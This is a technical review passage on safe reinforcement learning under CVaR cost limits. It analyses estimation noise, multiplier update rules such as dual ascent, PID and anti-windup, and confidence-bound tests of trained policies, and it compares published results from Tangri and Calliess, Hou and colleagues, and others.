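Tangri and Calliess measure noise by relative variance, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. At a relative variance of 1, the typical error is as large as the quantity itself. For the gradient of a constraint, estimated from N episodes, they derive

relative variance = R/(qN) − 1/N

q is the probability that an episode contributes to the estimate. R is the mean square of a contributing episode's term divided by the square of its mean, so it is at least 1. For the constraint value, the same expression is multiplied by the square of the ratio of the constraint's sampled part to the distance from the limit.

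The three kinds of constraint differ in q. Let p be the probability that an episode exceeds the limit, and f the probability that it has any cost at all:

| Constraint | Episodes that contribute | Relative variance scales as |
|---|---|---|
| Violation indicator | Cost above the limit d | 1/(pN) |
| CVaR | Cost above the VaR | 1/(εN) |
| Canary's two-moment constraint | Any cost | 1/(fN) |

For a CVaR gradient with ε = 0.02 and 20 episodes, the relative variance is at least 2.45, so the typical error is at least 1.6 times the size of the gradient. In a large batch, a small error in the VaR estimate η adds little to this, because the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression is flat at its minimum and changes only in proportion to the square of that error.

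The result rests on these assumptions:

- Costs are never negative, the episodes in a batch are independent, and the estimates are unbiased sample averages without a critic.
- The limit and the VaR are positive, and no single cost equal to the VaR has positive probability.
- R stays below a constant that does not depend on p, ε or f.
- The two moments in Canary's constraint do not nearly cancel, and neither do their gradients.
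- The distance from the limit stays in proportion to the sampled part of the constraint.

The last assumption applies only to constraint values. Exactly at the limit, the true constraint value is zero, so the relative variance is infinite for any estimator. The assumption can also fail when costs have a maximum. As ε shrinks, the VaR approaches that maximum and the CVaR hardly exceeds the VaR, so at a fixed distance from the limit the CVaR value becomes easier to estimate. The gradient does not become easier to estimate, because its lower bound holds for every policy.

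Canary's advantage disappears when costs are rare. Policy B, which has a cost of 500 in 4 per cent of episodes and zero otherwise, has f = 0.04, which is below a tail fraction of 0.05. Frequent costs don't guarantee the advantage either. If policy B also had a cost of 1 in all its other episodes, f would be 1, but the 500s would still account for nearly all of the second moment. R for that moment would be about 25, and its relative variance would be about the same as before. The third assumption allows this because R, though large, does not change with ε.

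Tangri and Calliess checked the scaling on IcyLake with 30 seeds, using critics for the gradients as the real algorithms do. The relative variance of the CVaR and indicator constraints grew as ε shrank, while Canary's stayed flat.

### Noise alone can raise λ

The rule that λ cannot be negative turns zero-mean noise into an upward push. To isolate the effect, suppose that the policy does not respond to λ and that its CVaR is exactly at the limit. Dual ascent is then

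λ ← max(0, λ + βn)

where β is the learning rate and n is the batch's estimation error, with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Errors in the two directions cancel on average except at zero, where λ can rise but cannot fall. Starting from zero, the average λ after K updates is roughly βs√(2K/π). With β = 0.05 and s = 14, it is a little over 5 after 100 updates and over 17 after 1,000.

If the CVaR is instead a distance g below the limit, λ would stay at zero without noise. With noise, its average settles at a value of at most βs²/(2g), which is about 2.4 when g = 2 and about 1 when g = 5. A lower learning rate reduces this unnecessary penalty in proportion, but also makes λ slower to respond to a real violation.

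A cap on λ pushes it down, whereas the floor at 0 pushes it up. With a cap at 10 and a CVaR exactly at the limit, λ eventually wanders over the whole range and averages about 5. Exact estimates would not produce a moderate λ either. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a fixed policy, the best multiplier jumps from zero to the cap as cost crosses the limit, so an intermediate λ can be right only because the policy responds to it.

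In real training, the policy responds to λ. When λ rises, the cost falls below the limit, which brings λ down again. The upward push from noise therefore matters most when λ is often near zero, which happens when the limit hardly restricts the policy. In that case, noise makes the agent more cautious than the limit requires.

Averaging over many batches removes noise but not bias. For example, fitting η to each batch of 20 exponential costs underestimates CVaR by 10 per cent on average. Dual ascent holds λ steady once the average estimate equals the limit, so with this bias and a limit of 40, the policy would settle at a true CVaR of about 44.

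### Delay and overshoot

Dual ascent adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. If the CVaR is 20 above the limit for ten updates and β = 0.05, λ rises by 10. λ is at its highest when the CVaR gets back to the limit, so it keeps pushing the cost down. It takes ten updates at 20 below the limit, or a hundred at 2 below, for λ to fall by 10 again.

A simple model shows why this produces oscillations. Let x be the amount by which cost exceeds the limit. Suppose that reward learning raises x by A per update and each unit of λ lowers it by B per update. Treating updates as continuous time,

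x′ = A − Bλ and λ′ = βx, so x″ = −βBx

This is the equation of a pendulum without friction. With β = 0.05 and B = 0.2, the cost swings above and below the limit about every 63 updates. In a real problem, the curvature of the reward and cost functions can damp these swings, so they may die out. Stooke and colleagues, who limited mean cost, saw oscillations or slow-settling overshoot in most of their Safety Gym tasks, with λ lagging the cost by a quarter of a cycle as the model predicts. A CVaR limit adds a further delay, because a new danger may not affect the estimate until a batch includes a bad episode.

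CPPO's threshold variable η introduces another cycle, because its gradient contains λ. In the earlier batch of 20 episodes, with ε = 0.1 and a limit of 50, a threshold of 100 left the policy with no tail penalty because the worst cost was 80. Suppose training starts with η = 100, λ = 0 and a learning rate of 0.05 for both variables. In the first update, λ rises by 2.5 and η does not move. η then falls faster as λ grows. After 19 updates, η reaches 80 and λ has passed 40. From then on, the penalty is λ/ε, or more than 400, for each unit by which an episode's cost exceeds η.

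The separate timescales that convergence proofs require would avoid this, but deep implementations rarely respect them.

### Proportional and derivative control

Stooke and colleagues replace dual ascent with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard device in engineering:

λ = max(0, K_P·x + K_I·I + K_D·(latest rise in cost))

The integral I is the running sum of violations, kept at or above zero. The proportional term responds to the current violation and disappears with it. The derivative term responds when cost is rising, even below the limit, and ignores decreases. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives dual ascent.

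In the pendulum model, the proportional term supplies the missing friction:

x″ = −K_P·B·x′ − βBx

With the numbers above, K_P = 1 is just enough to stop the oscillation.

Stooke and colleagues added the controller to PPO. When a four-legged robot had to press buttons, dual ascent made the cost oscillate at limits from 50 to 200, and K_P = 1 damped the oscillations. Raising the integral gain K_I also shrank them without a proportional term, but very high values reduced reward because λ swung between extremes and interrupted reward learning. Adding the proportional term reduced total violations in all four tasks where they swept K_I, for every value below 0.1. Derivative control removed an overshoot that remained with the other two terms.

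These experiments constrained the mean, which is far less noisy than the CVaR. For the exponential policy, K_P = 1 would add the whole estimation error to λ and move it by about 14 from batch to batch, compared with 0.7 under dual ascent. The derivative term is worse in one respect, because it counts only increases and so has a positive average under pure noise, about 0.56s for normally distributed errors. With s = 14, this adds roughly 8K_D to λ on average, before λ is clipped at zero, even though the policy has not changed.

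Stooke and colleagues smooth the cost before computing these two terms. Averaging the last ten batches would cut the standard deviation from 14 to 4.4, but the episodes in the estimate would then be 4.5 updates old on average, which restores some of the delay that PID control is meant to remove.

### Later tests of the multiplier update

Other researchers have found less benefit from PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and an ordinary Lagrangian trust-region method, even after considerable tuning. On a car navigation task, PID lowered mean cost during training from 16.7 to 13.7 but raised the 99th percentile from 64 to 83. A CVaR-constrained variant had a mean of 1.0 and a 99th percentile of 39, so changing the constrained quantity had a much larger effect than changing the controller.

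The broadest comparison comes from Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, and then with dual ascent and PID, using ten seeds and 35 million steps per run for the comparison. These are the average costs at the end of training on the four navigation tasks:

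| Task | Dual ascent, limit 10 | PID, limit 10 | Dual ascent, limit 25 | PID, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 9.6 | 4.1 | 19.9 | 23.4 |
| Goal | 9.1 | 27.5 | 25.5 | 30.8 |
| Button | 7.8 | 15.6 | 26.7 | 24.9 |
| Push | 8.9 | 10.7 | 25.4 | 20.4 |

Dual ascent met the stricter limit on all four tasks, and PID met it on only one. PID met the looser limit on three tasks and dual ascent on one, though its misses were small. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no update rule is consistently best. Even the fixed λ they selected from the sweep for each limit missed that limit in four of the eight cases.

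This is a weak test of proportional control, however, because K_P was 0.0001, so a violation of 10 added only 0.001 to λ through the proportional term. Since K_D was also zero, the experiment in effect compared two versions of integral control.

OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, documentation for the code library that Spoor and colleagues used, warns that a high initial λ or learning rate can lower reward, while low values can lead to violations. More elaborate controllers are designed to reduce this sensitivity. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate the disturbances that push cost up and use λ to cancel them. They also start with a temporary limit equal to the current cost and lower it smoothly to d. They report up to 74 per cent fewer violations and up to 67 per cent lower average cost than existing methods.

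Their update is a PID controller on the gap between cost and the temporary limit, plus a correction for the curvature of that limit. Making the estimator faster raises all three gains, so with a CVaR estimate, it would also pass more noise to the multiplier. Their theorem about smaller errors treats noise as a disturbance to the cost itself and does not cover mistakes in measuring the cost.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead adds a quadratic penalty on λ, so that λ rises gradually rather than jumping from zero to the cap. In the simplest form of this idea, λ equals the violation divided by a constant. If the constant is 5 and holding the policy's cost steady takes λ = 2, the cost has to stay 10 above the limit. The smoother response therefore leaves the cost above the intended limit unless the user compensates by setting a stricter one.

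Few studies test controller gains under a CVaR limit. Tangri and Calliess did so by tuning a PID version of CPPO at ε = 0.02, aiming to keep violations below 2 per cent. On EcoAnt, raising the proportional gain from 60 to 600 reduced violations to roughly twice that target, but gains of 1,200 or more made λ unstable and caused the reward to collapse. On IcyLake, all 12 settings ended with violation probabilities between 32 and 37 per cent, even when λ reached its cap. A better controller could not have helped there, because the tail penalty gave the policy no useful direction at any λ.

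### Anti-windup and critic disagreement in BCPPO

A cap prevents λ from growing without limit, but the controller's running sum of errors can keep growing after λ reaches the cap. The sum can also keep falling after λ reaches zero. Engineers call this windup. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026), which builds on PPO, keeps λ between 0 and 50 and freezes the sum whenever λ is at either limit and the latest error would push it past that limit.

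BCPPO needs this more than Stooke and colleagues' controller does, because it adds all three terms to the previous λ:

λ ← clip(λ + 0.2x + 0.02I + 0.05(x − previous x), 0, 50)

The previous λ already contains past violations, so the I term sums them a second time. Suppose the cost per step stays 0.5 below its limit for 100 updates and then jumps to 0.5 above. Without anti-windup, the I term has reached −50 by then and has to climb back to −5 before λ can rise, which takes 90 updates of continuous violation. With anti-windup, the I term stays near zero and λ rises at once.

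Hou and colleagues tested this by removing parts of BCPPO and training for 500,000 steps with five seeds. The cost was a small charge for large actions plus an occasional spike. The table gives the mean CVaR:

| Version | Button1 | Push1 | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full BCPPO | 0.414 | 0.515 | 0.007 |
| No anti-windup | 0.668 | 0.554 | 0.008 |
| No disagreement penalty | 0.356 | 0.550 | 0.009 |
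| Reward and cost not normalized separately | 0.234 | 0.934 | 0.011 |

Removing anti-windup raised the CVaR on every task, most clearly on Button1, where a robot navigates to buttons. Even there, the difference of 0.254 is only about 1.6 times its standard error, and each policy's CVaR is only its highest cost per step in 20 test episodes. The result is consistent with the windup calculation but is weak evidence by itself. It also concerns a mean-cost limit, since BCPPO's controller receives the average cost of the batch, not a CVaR estimate.

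BCPPO accounts for rare events through a separate penalty on critic disagreement. Five critics predict the mean future cost of each action. They start from different random weights, and each trains on a random four-fifths of the samples at every step. Hou and colleagues treat the predictions as a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and calculate the expected excess over μ + 1.795σ. Because the threshold moves with μ, the mean cancels and the expected excess is 0.0145σ. BCPPO multiplies this by 0.15 and adds the resulting penalty, about 0.002σ, to the cost advantage.

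Disagreement between critics, σ, measures uncertainty about the expected cost, not the risk in an episode's cost. Suppose an action costs 0 or 100 with equal probability and the critics have been trained on thousands of examples of it. They all predict 50, so σ is near zero although the outcome is very uncertain. The critics may also disagree about a harmless action because it is rare in their training data.

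Hou and colleagues' checks support this distinction. When they retrained the critics without one region of the data, disagreement identified that region better than when they deleted the same number of samples at random. But disagreement had almost no correlation with the size of the critics' errors (−0.03). It tended to be high at steps with cost spikes, though only seven of the 15 policies they examined had steps both with and without spikes.

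The penalty also depends on λ. BCPPO updates the policy with

(normalized reward advantage) − λ × (normalized sum of cost advantage and disagreement penalty)

When λ = 0, the second term is zero and the update is ordinary PPO. λ falls to zero when mean cost is well below its limit, which can happen even if a policy like B causes rare disasters. In the main experiments, λ was positive in only 14 per cent of logged updates, and in 0.1 per cent on the Ant task.

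To check the mechanism, Hou and colleagues copied partly trained policies and ran one update with the penalty and one without. For the four policies with λ = 0, the two updates gave identical results. For the five with λ above zero, the penalty tended to make actions with high disagreement less likely, but only one of the two tests chosen in advance gave a clear result. In the ablations, removing the penalty raised the CVaR slightly on two tasks and lowered it on the third.

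### Trust regions without a stored multiplier

Trust-region methods such as CPO, TRC and Canary calculate their multipliers from scratch at every update, so they have no λ that can wind up or lag behind the policy. When a single cost constraint binds, the multiplier is

ν = (bᵀH⁻¹g + ωx)/(bᵀH⁻¹b)

Here b and H are the constraint gradient and KL matrix from CPO's recovery step, g is the reward gradient, x is the estimated amount by which the constraint exceeds its limit, and ω is the multiplier on the trust region.

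Both x and b come from the current batch, so noise in either one changes the step immediately. Dual ascent with a small learning rate averages errors over many batches, but this calculation uses no information from earlier batches unless a critic provides it. If a trust-region method used the raw CVaR estimate for the exponential policy with a limit of 45, a quarter of its batches would wrongly show a violation, and a large enough apparent excess would cause a needless recovery step.

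Noise in b also makes bᵀH⁻¹b too large on average, so the algorithm overestimates how much risk one step can remove and may attempt a normal update when it needs a recovery step. The trust region limits the damage from any one bad batch. The line search helps less because it checks each candidate step against the same episodes that produced the error.

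## How to test whether a trained policy meets its CVaR limit

A sound test runs the finished policy on new episodes and adds up the cost of each one. The training algorithm's own risk estimate cannot show whether the policy meets its limit, because training favors policies for which that estimate is low and so tends to find ones whose risk it understates.

### A test on fresh episodes

The procedure has six steps:

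1. Freeze the policy, so that its parameters no longer change.
2. Decide how many episodes to run before seeing any results.
3. Draw starting states and layouts at random, as the constraint assumes.
4. Choose actions the way the policy will choose them in use.
5. Add up the cost named in the constraint, with the discount factor named in the constraint.
6. Compute an upper confidence bound on the CVaR, and pass the policy only if that bound is at or below d.

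Step 2 matters because developers often test many saved versions of a policy. Suppose 20 versions all exceed the limit slightly, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. With fresh episodes for each version, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The remedy is to pick a version using one set of episodes and test it on another.

Step 4 matters because PPO and trust-region methods train policies that sample their actions at random. Many evaluations use the policy's average action instead, which tests a different policy. Removing the randomness usually steadies a robot near a hazard, but it can leave the robot stuck against one. If the environment and starting state are not random either, every episode is identical and the CVaR equals the mean.

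Step 5 rules out substitutes such as cost per time step. A robot that falls over after 10 steps with a total cost of 1 has the same cost per step as a robot that walks for 1,000 steps with a total cost of 100.

### Why the sample CVaR runs low

The natural estimate is the average of the worst fraction ε of test episodes. It amounts to fitting η to the same episodes, which, as in training, makes it too low on average. For exponential costs with a mean of 10, the true CVaR at ε = 0.05 is 40, and the estimate behaves as follows:

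| Test episodes | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36.0 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 39.0 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 39.9 | 2.0 |

The bias shrinks quickly, and by 1,000 episodes the noise is a far larger problem. CVaR is harder to estimate when disasters are rare. Policy B has a cost of 500 in 4 per cent of episodes and a CVaR of 400, but the estimate from 100 episodes averages only 361.

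With 20 episodes at ε = 0.05, the estimate is the largest cost observed. Like a training batch, the sample has a 36 per cent chance of containing no episode from the true worst 5 per cent. The estimate can also be too high, and for the exponential costs it exceeds the true CVaR 31 per cent of the time.

### Confidence bounds for costs with a ceiling

A finite test cannot put an upper bound on the CVaR of an unbounded cost, because an event too rare to appear in the test could have an arbitrarily large cost. Most benchmark costs are bounded. For example, if each step has a cost of 0 or 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted total cannot exceed 100.

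Brown gave a bound for this case in 2007, in *Large Deviations Bounds for Estimating Conditional Value-at-Risk*. If costs lie between 0 and B, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

CVaR ≤ (sample CVaR) + B√(5 ln(3/δ)/(εn))

where n is the number of episodes. The proof assumes a continuous distribution. Costs that come in lumps break this assumption, but a tester can restore it by adding a tiny random amount to each total.

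In 2019, Thomas and Learned-Miller derived an alternative in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, which needs no continuity. They start from a known limit on how far a sample can misrepresent a distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed share of episodes below any cost level exceeds the true share by at most

s = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

and this holds at every cost level at once. The worst distribution that fits the data therefore takes a share s of the cheapest episodes and moves them up to the ceiling B. The CVaR of this altered sample is the bound. If s is larger than ε, the whole tail sits at the ceiling and the bound says nothing. At 95 per cent confidence and ε = 0.05, that happens with fewer than 600 episodes.

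A third route uses the fact that every fixed η gives a value at or above the true CVaR. The tester picks η from a separate batch, then needs only an upper bound on an ordinary mean, that of the excess (C − η)⁺. The empirical Bernstein bound, which Maurer and Pontil published in 2009, suits this well because it uses the observed variance, and rare excesses have a small variance compared with the square of the ceiling. If v is the sample variance of the excess, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true mean is at most

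(sample mean) + √(2v ln(2/δ)/n) + 7(B − η) ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

As an example, suppose the ceiling is 100, the limit is 25 and ε = 0.05. In 10,000 test episodes, 50 cost 60, another 450 cost 10 and the rest cost less. The worst 500 average 15, so the sample CVaR is well under the limit. With η = 10, the bounds at 95 per cent confidence are:

| Method | Upper bound on CVaR |
|---|---|
| Brown | 35.2 |
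| Thomas and Learned-Miller | 37.0 |
| Fixed threshold with empirical Bernstein | 18.5 |

This policy passes only with the fixed-threshold bound. Brown's bound adds 20.2 to the sample CVaR regardless of the observed costs, and cutting that margin to 10 would take about 41,000 episodes. The fixed-threshold bound does well here because its η is well chosen. A poor choice of η would loosen the bound but not invalidate it. At this confidence level, Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound is always tighter than Brown's when ε is above about 0.073, which includes TRC's usual setting of 0.125.

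### How many episodes a percentile claim needs

Violation probability is cheaper to test than CVaR, because it ignores the size of each violation. If the true probability were 0.02, a run of n episodes without a violation would have probability 0.98ⁿ. This first drops below 5 per cent at n = 149, so certifying a violation probability below 0.02 with 95 per cent confidence takes 149 clean episodes. Each violation in the test raises the number required:

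| Violations observed | Episodes needed to certify a probability below 0.02 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 149 |
| 1 | 236 |
| 2 | 313 |

For a probability below 0.05, 59 clean episodes are enough, and for 0.01 it takes 299.

These are the smallest tests that can pass a policy, and they fail many policies that meet the limit. A policy with a true violation probability of 0.01, half the allowance, completes 149 episodes without a violation only 22 per cent of the time. A test of 1,000 episodes that allows up to 12 violations gives the same assurance and passes this policy about 79 per cent of the time. A policy whose violation probability equals the allowance passes at most 5 per cent of the time, however long the test. Anyone who wants to certify a policy therefore has to train it to a stricter limit than the one it will be tested against.

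Showing that a policy meets a CVaR limit takes more test episodes than showing that its episodes rarely exceed that limit, even if none of them incurs a cost. After n cost-free episodes, the probability that an episode incurs any cost is at most about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. The CVaR is therefore at most about 3B/(εn), where B is the maximum undiscounted cost of an episode and ε is the tail fraction. With B = 1,000, a limit of 25 and ε = 0.05, it takes about 2,400 cost-free episodes to show that the CVaR is within the limit, compared with 59 to show that at most 5 per cent of episodes exceed it.

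Rejecting a bad policy can take far fewer episodes. If a policy meets its CVaR limit, its cost exceeds d in at most a fraction ε of episodes, so four violations in 20 episodes are enough to reject a policy at ε = 0.05. A low number of violations does not show that the policy meets the limit.

### Episodes and training seeds

Running more test episodes reduces the uncertainty about one policy, but not about what the same algorithm would produce when trained with a different random seed. Five policies with 100 test episodes each are not equivalent to 500 independent episodes, because all the episodes from one policy share its faults.

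If five training runs all meet the limit, the true share of runs that fail could still be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If 30 runs all meet it, that share could still be as high as about 10 per cent. Both figures assume that the test classifies each policy correctly.

Averaging CVaR over seeds can hide a policy that exceeds the limit. Suppose four policies never incur a cost and a fifth incurs a cost of 100 in 20% of its episodes. At ε = 0.05, their CVaRs are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 100. The average of 20 meets a limit of 25, but the fifth policy's CVaR is four times the limit.

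In Tangri and Calliess's test of Canary on IcyLake, the average violation probability over 30 runs was 0.016, within the allowance of 0.02, but four of the runs exceeded that allowance. At least one of the four must have averaged more than 10 per cent violations, because the reported standard error of 0.007 is too large for all of them to have exceeded it only slightly. Tangri and Calliess also report the share of runs that met the allowance, so readers can tell that some did not.

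### A safe final policy and safe training

Violations during training matter if the policy learns on a real robot. If it learns in a simulator, only the final policy can hurt anyone. An algorithm may violate the limit during early exploration and still produce a final policy that meets it. A run that was safe on average can also end at an iteration where the policy exceeds the limit.

Tangri and Calliess measure each run's violation probability over the second half of training, while the policy is still changing. Suppose they split this period into 12 equal blocks, as they do for a separate stability measure, and the violation probability is 0.2 in one block and 0.002 in the other eleven. The average is 0.0185, so the run counts as safe.

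The stability measure, which is meant to detect such swings, is the standard deviation of the violation probability across the 12 blocks, after subtracting the variation expected from random sampling. Even a frozen policy with a 1 per cent violation probability would have an observed violation rate that varied by about half a percentage point between blocks of 400 episodes. In the example, the measure would be about 0.055. Canary's averages over 30 runs were between 0.001 and 0.007, so large swings were not typical, though individual runs could still have been unstable.

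### What published evaluations measured

The table sets out the main evaluations of eight algorithms. The CVaR-CPO row describes Tangri and Calliess's retest of that algorithm.

| Algorithm | Limited in training | Measured | Data | Source of CVaR figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRC | CVaR of discounted cost | Hazard entries per step | 5 seeds, number of simulated test episodes and action mode not given | Gaussian formula |
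| CPPO | Lower-tail CVaR of discounted reward | Mean return | 10 seeds | No CVaR figure |
| CVaR-CPO (retest) | CVaR of undiscounted cost | Violation probability | Second half of training, random actions, 30 seeds | No CVaR figure |
| QCPO | Quantile of discounted cost | Violation probability | Latest 100 training episodes, random actions, 10 seeds | No CVaR figure |
| SDAC | Gaussian estimate of CVaR | Average cost, total violations | Violations counted over the whole of training | No CVaR figure |
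| EVO | Mean cost plus a fitted margin | Average cost | Training episodes, random actions, 6 seeds | No CVaR figure |
| Canary | Cantelli bound on undiscounted cost | Violation probability | Second half of training, random actions, 30 seeds | No CVaR figure |
| BCPPO | Mean cost per step | CVaR of cost per step | 20 test episodes per policy, deterministic actions, 5 seeds | Largest of 20 samples |

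No row includes a confidence bound on the CVaR of the quantity the algorithm limits. Larger tests are feasible, since the WCSAC and SRCPO tests described earlier used 300 and 500 episodes.

The results for CPPO, SDAC and EVO are means, which give too little information about the tail to support any claim about CVaR. EVO's mean also cannot support its claim of zero violations. Gao and colleagues count the training episodes that exceed the limit, but they report the count only as part of a score that also includes reward, so readers cannot recover it.

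The real-robot test of TRC shows how much the Gaussian formula can matter. Kim and Oh report a mean violation rate of 0.004 over ten episodes and a CVaR of 0.024, just under the limit of 0.025. Under the Gaussian formula, these figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.012, which is what ten episodes would give if one had a rate of 0.04 and the rest had zero. At ε = 0.125 the tail is the worst 1.25 episodes, so the CVaR computed from those samples would be 0.04/1.25 = 0.032, which is over the limit. Rounding in the published figures is too small to change this. Neither CVaR value is a direct test of the training constraint, but the claim that TRC satisfied its constraint on the real robot depends on using the Gaussian formula.

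QCPO aims for a violation probability of 10 or 20 per cent, and its evidence is better suited to that goal. At a true probability of 0.10, an estimate from 100 episodes has a standard error of 0.03, and the average over ten runs has a standard error of about 0.01. The results can therefore support the claim that violation probabilities were close to target on average across runs, but not that each policy met its target. Jung and colleagues see QCPO's use of the whole allowed violation probability as an advantage, because a more cautious policy would get less reward. However, policies this close to the limit would usually fail a confidence test at that same limit.

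In the retest of CVaR-CPO, a policy that met the CVaR limit would also have had a violation probability of at most 0.02. On EcoAnt, the average violation probability was above 0.02 in all 30 runs, so every run must have included policies that broke the limit.

Canary's 30 runs on EcoAnt are good evidence that violations stayed rare late in training, with an average probability of 0.002. They are weaker evidence that the policies met the CVaR limit. Meeting the Cantelli constraint would have guaranteed that limit, but Tangri and Calliess found that every run on EcoAnt and on their navigation task settled outside the constraint. It requires the mean to be at least 7 standard deviations from the limit, and the median distances were 6.1 on EcoAnt and 5.0 on the navigation task. The CVaR on EcoAnt was probably still under the limit, because violations made up only about a tenth of the tail, but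 the published figures are not enough to confirm this. On IcyLake, 22 of the 30 runs ended up inside the constraint.

BCPPO's evaluation at least uses observed costs instead of a formula. Of the 175 final policies that Hou and colleagues trained across all methods, 18 had a mean cost within the limit but a largest observed cost above it. This is a useful warning about mean-cost limits, but it doesn't prove that all 18 had a true CVaR above the limit, because the largest of 20 observed costs is often higher than the CVaR.

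Hou and colleagues also evaluated every policy on the same 20 seeds. This makes comparisons between policies fairer, because no policy gets easier starting conditions. But if those seeds leave out a dangerous layout, no policy trained on that task is tested on it, and training more policies would not reveal the problem.

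## What head-to-head experiments found about constraint satisfaction

Results from different papers are hard to compare because each uses its own tasks, limits and training budgets, but a few studies train several algorithms under one protocol. In the most direct comparison of CVaR-constrained algorithms, Tangri and Calliess ran CPPO and CVaR-CPO against their own algorithm, Canary, which limits the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation.

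### A 2 per cent allowance on three tasks

Tangri and Calliess set ε = 0.02, so at most 2 per cent of episodes may exceed the cost limit. They also trained PPO with no constraint, and a version of CPO that gives each violating episode a cost of 1 and limits the average. The tasks were:

- EcoAnt, the battery-limited robot, with a limit of 150.
- PointGoal, a rebuilt version of a Safety Gymnasium navigation task, with a limit of 100.
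- IcyLake, in a version where each visit to an icy tile costs 1, with a limit of 5.5.

The table gives the average violation probability over the second half of training. The number in brackets is how many of the 30 runs averaged 0.02 or less.

| | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 0.694 (0) | 0.512 (0) | 0.308 (0) |
| CPO on violations | 0.030 (0) | 0.060 (0) | 0.041 (2) |
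| CPPO | 0.048 (1) | 0.045 (14) | 0.354 (0) |
| CVaR-CPO | 0.038 (0) | 0.015 (26) | 0.020 (16) |
| Canary | 0.002 (30) | 0.011 (26) | 0.016 (26) |

A policy with a violation probability above 0.02 also breaks the CVaR limit, but a policy with a lower probability may still break it.

At some point in the second half of training, CPPO broke its CVaR limit in at least 29 runs on EcoAnt, 16 on PointGoal and all 30 on IcyLake. CVaR-CPO broke it in at least 30 runs on EcoAnt, 4 on PointGoal and 14 on IcyLake. The other runs may or may not have met the limit. The table doesn't show how large the excess was. IcyLake costs are whole numbers, so a policy that violates too often there has a CVaR of at least 6 against the limit of 5.5, but it could be far higher.

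A CVaR limit is stricter than the allowance in the table, so both algorithms would have met the allowance easily if they had solved their own constrained problems. They failed because of errors in estimation and optimization. Each EcoAnt update used 100 steps from each of 20 simulated robots. If no robot finished more than one episode in those 100 steps, a batch contained at most 0.4 tail episodes on average.

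CPPO's average on PointGoal combines 14 runs that stayed within the allowance with 16 that must therefore have averaged more than 6 per cent violations. On IcyLake, CPPO exceeded the limit more often than unconstrained PPO.

The CPO variant had fewer violations and higher reward than both CVaR methods on EcoAnt, although its cost signal records only whether an episode broke the limit. This fits the variance formulas from the section on multipliers, since an indicator estimate uses more data than a CVaR estimate when more than 2 per cent of episodes break the limit.

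### The reward each method gave up

These are the average rewards over the same period:

| | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1,321 | 69.0 | 1.00 |
| CPO on violations | 203 | 12.1 | 0.96 |
| CPPO | 48 | 7.3 | 1.00 |
| CVaR-CPO | 123 | 6.4 | 0.93 |
| Canary | 81 | 4.0 | 0.67 |

Canary earned about 6 per cent as much reward as PPO on EcoAnt and PointGoal. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since PPO breaks the limit in most episodes, but nobody knows the best reward a policy within the allowance could earn. On EcoAnt, Canary used only a tenth of its allowance, which suggests it could have earned more. CPPO did worse than Canary on both counts there.

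The results on PointGoal were much closer. CVaR-CPO and Canary each had 26 runs within the allowance. CVaR-CPO earned 2.4 more reward on average, but the standard error of that difference is about 2.1.

On IcyLake, Canary's 0.67 probably means it reached the goal in about two-thirds of episodes, since the game IcyLake is based on gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.33, so some runs must have reached the goal far less often than others. CVaR-CPO nearly always reached the goal, but only 16 of its runs stayed within the allowance.

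Tangri and Calliess tuned CPPO more than any other method. They tried at least 12 combinations of settings per task and re-ran the leading candidates with 30 seeds before choosing one, but no combination met the allowance on EcoAnt or IcyLake. They did not run such a search for CVaR-CPO, so better settings might have helped it. Some of their task choices also favoured Canary. They chose limits that some policy could meet under Canary's stricter constraint, and every movement in EcoAnt incurs a cost, which gives Canary the frequent costs it needs for stable estimates.

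### BCPPO's 175 runs

Hou and colleagues compared BCPPO, which combines a mean-cost limit with a penalty for disagreement between cost critics, with six other algorithms. They trained each on five tasks, with five seeds and a million steps per run. Two of the six are versions of PPO that account for the tail of the cost distribution. One is an algorithm they call CPPO. The other, QR PPO, has a critic with 32 quantile outputs and adds the average of the outputs above the 95th percentile to the cost advantage. Three more limit the mean cost: PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, CPO, and first-order constrained optimization in policy space (FOCOPS). The sixth is their own reproduction of WCSAC, an off-policy algorithm.

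The experiments used an artificial cost instead of the tasks' built-in ones. The cost of each step is a small multiple of the action's squared magnitude, plus 5 or 10 if the vector of the robot's sensor readings has a magnitude above 15. Entering a hazard adds no cost in itself, so the navigation results don't show whether the robots avoided hazards.

The table gives the CVaR of cost per step at ε = 0.05, averaged over the five policies, with the return in brackets. Each policy had only 20 test episodes, so its CVaR is the largest cost observed in them.

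| | Goal1 | Button1 | Push1 | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost limit | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.016 | 3.4 |
| BCPPO | 0.17 (17.4) | 0.25 (15.3) | 0.20 (0.72) | 0.013 (773) | 0.16 (1,287) |
| CPPO | 0.05 (17.1) | 0.28 (14.2) | 0.28 (0.19) | 0.009 (607) | 0.07 (910) |
| QR PPO | 0.35 (10.0) | 0.42 (18.6) | 0.28 (0.32) | 0.011 (533) | 0.12 (797) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.01 (18.8) | 1.35 (14.8) | 1.33 (0.41) | 0.099 (3,498) | 0.54 (3,943) |
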